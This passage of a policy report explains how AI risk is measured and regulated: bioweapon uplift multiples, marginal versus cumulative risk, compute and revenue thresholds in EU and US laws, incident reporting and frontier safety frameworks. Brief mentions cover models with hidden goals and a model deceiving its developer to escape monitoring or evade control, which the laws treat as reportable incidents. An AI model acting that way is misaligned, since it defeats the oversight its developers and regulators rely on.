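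Sohl-Dickstein is right that the kind of failure matters, because consistent and inconsistent errors call for different remedies. But the evidence on how model size affects consistency is limited. Error-incoherence clearly rose with capability in two settings, a survey of opinions and an experiment with small models on an artificial task. None of the experiments tested a model with a hidden goal, and measuring incoherence requires a known correct answer, which is usually missing in the situations that worry people most. The results support a forecast that models' errors will be less consistent on longer tasks, but they are weak evidence about whether a far more capable AI would have a consistent goal of its own.

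### Uplift multiples

Developers use a different relative measure, the uplift multiple, when they test whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. In an uplift trial, one group works on a task with an AI model and a control group works without it. The multiple is the first group's average score divided by the control group's.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group, which had only the internet, scored 25% on average. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times the control group's score, and the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 42%, about 1.7 times.

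Anthropic published the scores as well as the multiple, so readers can also express the result as a gain of 38 percentage points, or as a halving of the points that participants failed to get, from 75% to 37%. A multiple alone would not allow these conversions, and neither do OpenAI's 65–80% cuts in unsatisfactory answers, which were published without a starting level.

The starting level matters even more when a score is used to estimate the success of real attacks. A score of 63% on a written plan doesn't mean that 63% of attackers would succeed, since most of the difficulty may lie in the laboratory work. If AI multiplied the real chance of success by 2.5, for example, the increase in percentage points would depend on the chance of success without AI.

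| Chance of success without AI | Chance with AI | Extra successes per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 in 10,000 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.5 in 100 | 150 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.5 in 10 | 1,500 |

The multiple is 2.5 in every row, but the number of extra successes differs by a factor of 1,000.

A high starting level also limits the multiple. Scores can't exceed 100%, so if the control group scores 25%, the group using the model can score at most four times as high. If a developer would act only on a fivefold uplift, a trial with that control group could never lead it to act, however dangerous the model was.

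Because scores can't exceed 100%, multiples can make AI look less useful to experts than it may be. Suppose a model raises novices' scores from 5% to 15% and experts' scores from 60% to 90%. The uplift is 3 for the novices and 1.5 for the experts, but the experts gained 30 points and the novices 10. If only plans scoring above 80% had any chance of working, all of the added danger would come from the experts.

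Small control groups add uncertainty, because an error in the denominator changes the multiple. If the true average without AI in Anthropic's trial was 20% rather than 25%, the uplift from Claude Opus 4 would be 3.2 times. If it was 30%, the uplift would be 2.1 times.

### A baseline that moves

The control group's tools also change over time. People without the newest model can usually still use last year's, so a developer has to decide whether the control group can use it too. Suppose people score 25% with no AI, and 40%, 55% and 70% with three successive models.

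| | Score | Compared with no AI | Compared with the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| Model 2 | 55% | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Model 3 | 70% | 2.8 times | 1.3 times |

Each model adds 15 points. Uplift keeps growing when measured against no AI, but keeps shrinking when measured against the previous model. Both columns are correct. The second-to-last column shows the total change since people had no AI, and the last column shows what changes when a developer releases one more model.

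Small multiples also compound. If each of ten releases improves an attacker's chances by 10% over the one before, together they multiply those chances by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. That is about the same as the effect of Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's trial.

### Marginal and total risk

The risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it is called its marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

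Anterola and colleagues' model of AI misuse also subtracts the risk that exists without the AI. What remains is called marginal risk, a term that became common in debates about open-weight models after Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics should compare such models with existing technology, including web search. If a library book explains a dangerous procedure as clearly as a chatbot does, withholding the chatbot's answer prevents little harm.

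Marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision that doesn't affect what anyone else does. A developer that holds back a model can prevent only the harm the model would have added.

The main objection is that many small additions can make a large total. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1% and each of five releases raises it by 0.8 percentage points. If every developer accepts any addition below 1 point, all five releases go ahead and the chance of an attack rises to 5%. Each developer compared its model with a world that already contained the earlier ones, so no one had to justify the full 4-point increase.

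A version of the problem arises even when the additions don't build on each other. Suppose that any one of five similar models would raise the risk from 1% to 5%, and that the other four would add nothing further. Once all five are available, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would make no difference, but if all of them withdrew their models, the risk would drop back to 1%.

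In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. Together, the presses cause severe pain. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of the effects of a set of acts it belongs to, even if its own effect is imperceptible.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the additions do sum correctly if each one is measured from the situation just before it. If R₀ is the risk before any release and Rₙ the risk after n of them, then

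(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

Nothing is lost as long as someone keeps the running total. Adding up risks each measured against a world without AI can be a worse mistake. In the example of the five similar models, each model adds 4 points compared with that world, so the sum would be 20 points, but together they add only 4.

The reply resolves the arithmetic but leaves open who would track the total. No single developer has a reason to, and a series of small measurements, each with its own error, could miss a steady rise. The reply also assumes that one company's release doesn't affect the others. But a release can push competitors to launch sooner or give them a stronger model to copy, in which case the risk it adds includes part of the risk from what they do.

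A developer can address much of this by keeping a fixed comparison alongside the moving one. For example, it could give one control group the newest rival models and another only the tools available in a chosen year. A regulator with authority over all five companies should look at the total added risk, because it can prevent all 4 points even when no company can prevent any of them alone.

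## How do laws and company rules use size, rates and counts?

Laws on advanced AI mostly use size to decide which developers they cover, and an absolute amount of harm to decide which events matter. They rarely mention rates. The table lists the main rules in the European Union and the United States as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who it covers | Deadline for reporting an incident | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
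| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the European Commission designates | 2 to 15 days, under a code of practice | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, whatever their size | 2, 10 or 15 days | Most duties postponed |
| EU Digital Services Act | Extra duties above 45 million monthly users in the EU | – | In force |
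| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same lines as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | From January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Frontier developers; audits above $500 million in revenue | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | From January 2027, audits from 2028 |

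California's is the only one of the three state laws already in force. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York delayed enforcement to give developers time to prepare. The dates for Illinois come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law's yearly outside audit as the first that any US law requires.

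artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems in the EU. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), passed that July, postponed most of the duties for these systems and acknowledges that technical standards and national authorities were running late. Few companies are likely to be filing these reports yet.

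### Compute, revenue and users

The EU uses training compute as a stand-in for capability. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act (European Commission), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer can contest this presumption by showing that its model's capabilities don't pose a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

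The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk, and it considers reach when doing so. Its criteria, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of registered end-users, for which they give no figure. Another criterion is a high impact on the EU market because of reach, which the law presumes once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Passing that number doesn't by itself place a model in the systemic-risk category, because the Commission has to consider the other criteria too.

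Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, that wide use creates risks that have little to do with advanced capability. A chatbot that slightly favours one side of a political question has almost no effect on one user, but it could shift public opinion if tens of millions of people consult it. The researchers doubt that reach alone could cause a catastrophe, but they think harms from wide use are almost certainly happening already, which nobody can say of AI-assisted biological attacks.

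Röttger and colleagues propose that every company serving more than a few thousand users report how many people use each of its general-purpose models each month. The regulator would add up the figures for each model and take reach into account once the total was in the millions. This would partly solve the problem of counting open-weight models' users, because each company that hosts a copy would report its own users. The total would still leave out people who run a model on their own computers. It would also leave out people who only read or watch what a model produces, because the proposal counts only those who interact with it directly.

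The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, sets its strictest duties by number of users. These duties, which include yearly risk assessments and independent audits, apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Services must publish their user numbers every six months. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. The duties apply only after the European Commission designates a service, and they start four months after that.

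California's law sets thresholds for both compute and revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. Every developer of such a model must report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about it. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that this last requirement applies to five to eight companies.

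New York copied both numbers, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Its law exempts university research and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California's law has no such geographical limit.

### The case for thresholds

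A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts training, and it knows its revenue. Harm rates are much harder to use as a legal trigger, because nobody knows a model's harm rate in real use until people are using it, and the company that would have to comply holds the data. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the state's thresholds each year, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check the answer.

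Thresholds also limit compliance costs for smaller companies. A stated aim of SB 53 is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the EU's July 2026 law extends some of the relief for small businesses to mid-sized ones. A company with ten employees might need one of them to work full-time on risk reports that a large developer could produce with an existing team.

The third reason is potential harm at scale. A model trained with more compute is more likely to have dangerous capabilities, and a fault in a popular product can reach millions of people within hours, as happened with the GPT-4o update. Compute and revenue are both imperfect measures of this potential harm. Röttger and colleagues reject revenue as a test for which companies must report, because a small company can have many users.

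### Who falls outside them

Many small deployers can together do more harm than one large one. If 5,000 companies each ran a small model that answered 100,000 queries a day and caused 10 harms per million queries, each company would cause one harm a day. Together they would cause 5,000, compared with 2,000 for System B, the popular chatbot in the earlier example. None of them would come near the thresholds of $500 million in revenue or 10²⁵ operations. Counting all the users of each model would reveal the problem if the companies shared one open-weight model, but not if they used 5,000 different ones.

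A small firm with a dangerous model can also fall outside these rules. The opening findings of SB 53 acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need another law. One reason is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations at first would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ four years later, which is below both the Californian and the European thresholds. The European Commission can change its threshold as the technology develops, but a threshold low enough to cover every such model would also cover many harmless ones.

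System B's developer is large enough for the state laws on frontier models to cover it, but those laws address catastrophes, not the 2,000 ordinary harms that System B causes each day despite its low harm rate.

### More than 50 people in a single incident

Both California and New York define catastrophic risk by an absolute amount of harm. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

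- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up over many incidents. If a chatbot contributed to one suicide a day, 365 people would die in a year, but no incident would have more than one victim. Advice to a suicidal user isn't on the list of three acts either, so the definition would exclude these deaths even if they all happened on the same day. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to the California State Assembly. Halving it extended the definition to smaller disasters, but harms from separate incidents still aren't added together.

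Neither law defines a single incident, and it isn't always obvious what counts as one. Suppose an AI agent running without supervision steals $100 from each of 20 million people. The loss is $2 billion, twice the limit, if the whole campaign is one incident, but the largest loss is $100 if each theft is a separate incident. New York's law does specify that a fall in the value of a company's shares is not property damage.

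The definition also gives no frequency. The Dutch guideline for hazardous sites, by contrast, states how rare an accident with a given number of deaths must be. A developer has to decide whether "foreseeable and material" means a chance of 1 in 100 a year or 1 in 10,000. Both states also apply a marginal-risk test. They exclude risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form, so whether a risk counts depends on what else people can find.

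A narrow definition makes sense because legislators wrote these laws for events that existing law handles badly, and a family that loses someone can already sue. But a regulator cannot use reports of catastrophes to measure the total harm AI does.

### Incident reports without exposure

Developers in California must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours, and so does Illinois, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

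The reporting form in California and New York covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Neither state asks how many people were using the model or how many queries it answered. From January 2027, the Californian office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming developers. The reports stay exempt from public records requests. Without usage figures, readers of the summary won't be able to tell whether a rise in incidents comes from more dangerous models or from more use.

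New York could fix this without a new law. The office that runs its scheme is allowed to add reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, as a usage figure would.

The EU's reports contain more detail but no more exposure data. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone died and 2 if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a widespread infringement. One death is enough, so the duty covers far smaller harms than the state laws do. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what companies that signed the code of practice must tell the authorities, including the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the root cause. The list does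 not include the number of users. Companies must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident. The Commission later published a matching form, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

Other industries also usually require reports only of severe harm. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine of them, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and warn that a threshold set too low would flood the authorities with reports of little use. But few incidents are severe. In one hospital study they cite, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Wei and Heim therefore recommend voluntary channels for near misses, as in aviation, where NASA has collected more than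 2 million confidential reports since 1975. The state laws include one kind of near miss. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test, counts as a critical safety incident if the deception clearly raises catastrophic risk.

Vague definitions make it easier for companies to avoid reporting incidents. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that excused companies from reporting a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted. Some companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An AI developer could use the words "materially contribute" to avoid reporting in a similar way.

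Some other laws require companies to report exposure. Companies that test self-driving cars in California report the miles they drive and their collisions. Under the EU's medical device rules, makers of all but the lowest-risk devices must regularly report sales volume, an estimate of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. Some AI systems are medical devices, so their makers already have to collect the denominator that most AI incident reports lack.

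### Prevalence on social media

Social media companies publish rates beside totals, which AI companies rarely do. Meta's main rate is prevalence, the estimated share of all views on Facebook or Instagram that are views of content that breaks its rules:

prevalence = views of rule-breaking content / all views

It counts views because a post that a million people see can do more harm than one that nobody sees. Meta estimates the figure by taking a sample of views and having reviewers label the content. Since violations are rare, it samples more heavily where it expects to find them and then corrects for this. Suppose 1% of views are of suspicious content, of which 8% breaks the rules, and that 0.02% of the rest does. The prevalence is

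(1% × 8%) + (99% × 0.02%) ≈ 0.1%

A random sample of 10,000 views would contain about 10 violations. If the company instead took 5,000 views from each group and weighted the results by the groups' true sizes, the sampling error would fall by about a third. For the rarest violations, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta has sometimes published only an upper limit, because even a large sample contains too few cases.

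YouTube's violative view rate works in much the same way. The company samples views, reviewers judge the videos, and the rate is the share of views that went to rule-breaking videos, including those YouTube later removed.

| | Rate | Removals in the same quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, hate speech, third quarter of 2020 | 0.10–0.11% of views | 22.1 million pieces of content |
| YouTube, all violations, fourth quarter of 2020 | 0.16–0.18% of views | 9.3 million videos |

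Critics usually object that these percentages sound negligible even though the totals are enormous. Neither company published its total number of views beside its rate, so outsiders have to guess. Facebook had about 1.8 billion daily users in late 2020. If each saw 100 posts a day, 0.1% would be 180 million views of hate speech a day. If people watched 5 billion YouTube videos a day, 0.17% would be 8.5 million views a day. YouTube announced that its rate had fallen by more than 70% since late 2017. By the break-even rule, if total viewing had grown 3.3-fold over the same period, a 70% fall in the rate would not have reduced the number of these views.

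The removal totals don't fill the gap, because they count what a company caught, while the rate estimates what people saw. The two can move in opposite directions. After Meta cut back its automated enforcement in early 2025, it removed less content, while the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Someone who looked only at removals might have thought the site had less harmful content than before.

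Each company also measures violations of its own rules, so a company can lower its rate by allowing more content. And an average over all views doesn't show who saw the content. If 0.1% of views are of hate speech, everyone might see a little or a small group might see a lot.

Even so, an AI company that published the same pair of figures would give the public much more information than it has now. The closest equivalent is OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, but unlike prevalence, it measures users' distress rather than the platform's failures.

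### Company safety frameworks

AI developers' own frameworks base most of their limits on capability. SB 53 reinforces this by requiring large developers to explain in a plan how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with a fixed baseline of the tools available in 2021. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, far above California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It covers only harms that would be sudden or impossible to remedy, which leaves out most harms that accumulate slowly through wide use. In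 the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked risks and left it to other policies.

Google DeepMind did the opposite on persuasion, adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework lists "critical capability levels" for each kind of risk, and several of these levels depend on whether a model could lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is the closest any of the three companies comes to a limit on expected harm, but the framework gives no number for "severe" and no method for including the number of users.

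Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a size threshold. In the versions in use in 2025, one trigger for a full new assessment was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also reflects better training methods. The safeguards, however, depended on capability. The third version, from February 2026, relies more on regular risk reports, in which Anthropic gives its overall judgement of the danger from its models.

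None of these versions sets a maximum failure rate, a ceiling on expected total harm, or any limit that automatically tightens as reach grows. A company can still consider reach when judging whether its safeguards are good enough, but it doesn't have to use a stricter figure for a billion users than for a million. By the break-even rule, a hundredfold rise in dangerous requests would cancel a 99% cut in the share that gets past its safeguards.

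Capability limits do have an advantage for the worst risks. A single attacker with a sufficiently capable model could kill thousands of people, so even a model with few users could be dangerous, and no developer can run enough tests to measure the rate of such an event. Total use is also a poor measure of exposure to these risks. If ChatGPT gained 100 million users who only wanted help with homework, the danger of a biological attack would barely change. A limit that became stricter as use grew would have to be based on the number of serious attempts at misuse, which companies can only estimate from the attempts they detect. For everyday harms such as bad medical advice, the number of relevant conversations is much easier to measure, and a developer could set a weekly ceiling on failures now.
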